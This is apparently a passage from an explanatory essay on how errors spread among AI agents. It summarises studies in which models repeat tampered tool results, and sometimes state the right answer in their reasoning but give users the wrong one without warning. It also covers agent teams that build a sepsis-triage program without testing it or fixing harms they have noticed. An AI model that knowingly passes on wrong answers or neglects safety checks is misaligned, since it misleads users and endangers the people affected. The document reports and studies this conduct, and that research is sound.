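Suppose each agent introduces an error 5 per cent of the time. If the checks catch half of the inherited errors, about 9.5 per cent of the work will be faulty. If the checks get worse without anyone noticing and catch only a tenth, the figure rises to about 34 per cent. With no checks, all the work eventually becomes faulty. Even perfect checks leave 5 per cent faulty, because they catch only inherited errors.

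Anand and Singh then suppose that a check that uses few resources may have degraded and that the agent gets imperfect signs of this. In the case they solve fully, where agents introduce new errors equally often either way, the agent should use this check, if at all, only while it has little reason to suspect it. Once suspicion passes a certain level, the agent should switch to a check that uses more resources, or stop checking if such checks use more than they save. Adapting this way helped in some of their simulations and made no difference in others, such as those with uninformative warning signs. The simulations involve no language models, so they are evidence about the mathematics and not about how agents behave.

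Real agents don't seem to weigh such signs well. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the results that 14 models got from their tools. When a web search returned a plausible but false answer, the models repeated it 68 per cent of the time on average, and 56 per cent of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching.

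Trusting a search over one's own memory can be reasonable, particularly about facts that change. An evidentialist could call many of these false beliefs justified, because searches are usually good evidence. Other cases are harder to defend. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that doesn't change, but several switched to Albert II after an altered search. When the search returned an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models still repeated it about one time in eight.

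Sometimes a model questioned a tool's result in its reasoning, and even stated the right answer, but gave the user the wrong one without a warning. So an agent that checks a result and notices a problem still has to act on it. Yang and colleagues found that telling the models to verify what their tools returned reduced these errors for all three kinds of tool they tested, and mostly preserved accuracy when the tools were right.

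### Do teams of agents check less?

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and this can leave nobody checking the result as a whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this task if the program misses it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

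Single agents wrote some of the programs, and teams of one manager and eight coders wrote others. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Across all five models, the estimated gap between teams and single agents was 24 points. It fell to 18 after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the whole program,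 to 17 after also adjusting for whether anyone had noticed the harm, and to 4 after also adjusting for whether anyone had tried to fix it. Failing to fix known problems therefore seems to have mattered more than failing to test, although the size of each drop depends partly on the order of the adjustments.

The evidence is weaker for a second task, building a program to recommend news articles. Teams did worse there too, by 3 to 17 points, but testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five models are Anthropic's. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged from the transcripts what the agents had done. It had access to each program's results, which might have influenced its judgments.

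The comparison also uses the single agent's choice as the standard. A program that misses more patients costs less, so a low safety score alone doesn't prove that a team was careless. But few people would defend saving money by missing fatal infections, and a team that never ran its program didn't know it was making that trade-off.

Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was then 26 points higher than with an ordinary team, about the same gain as from replacing the team with a single agent.
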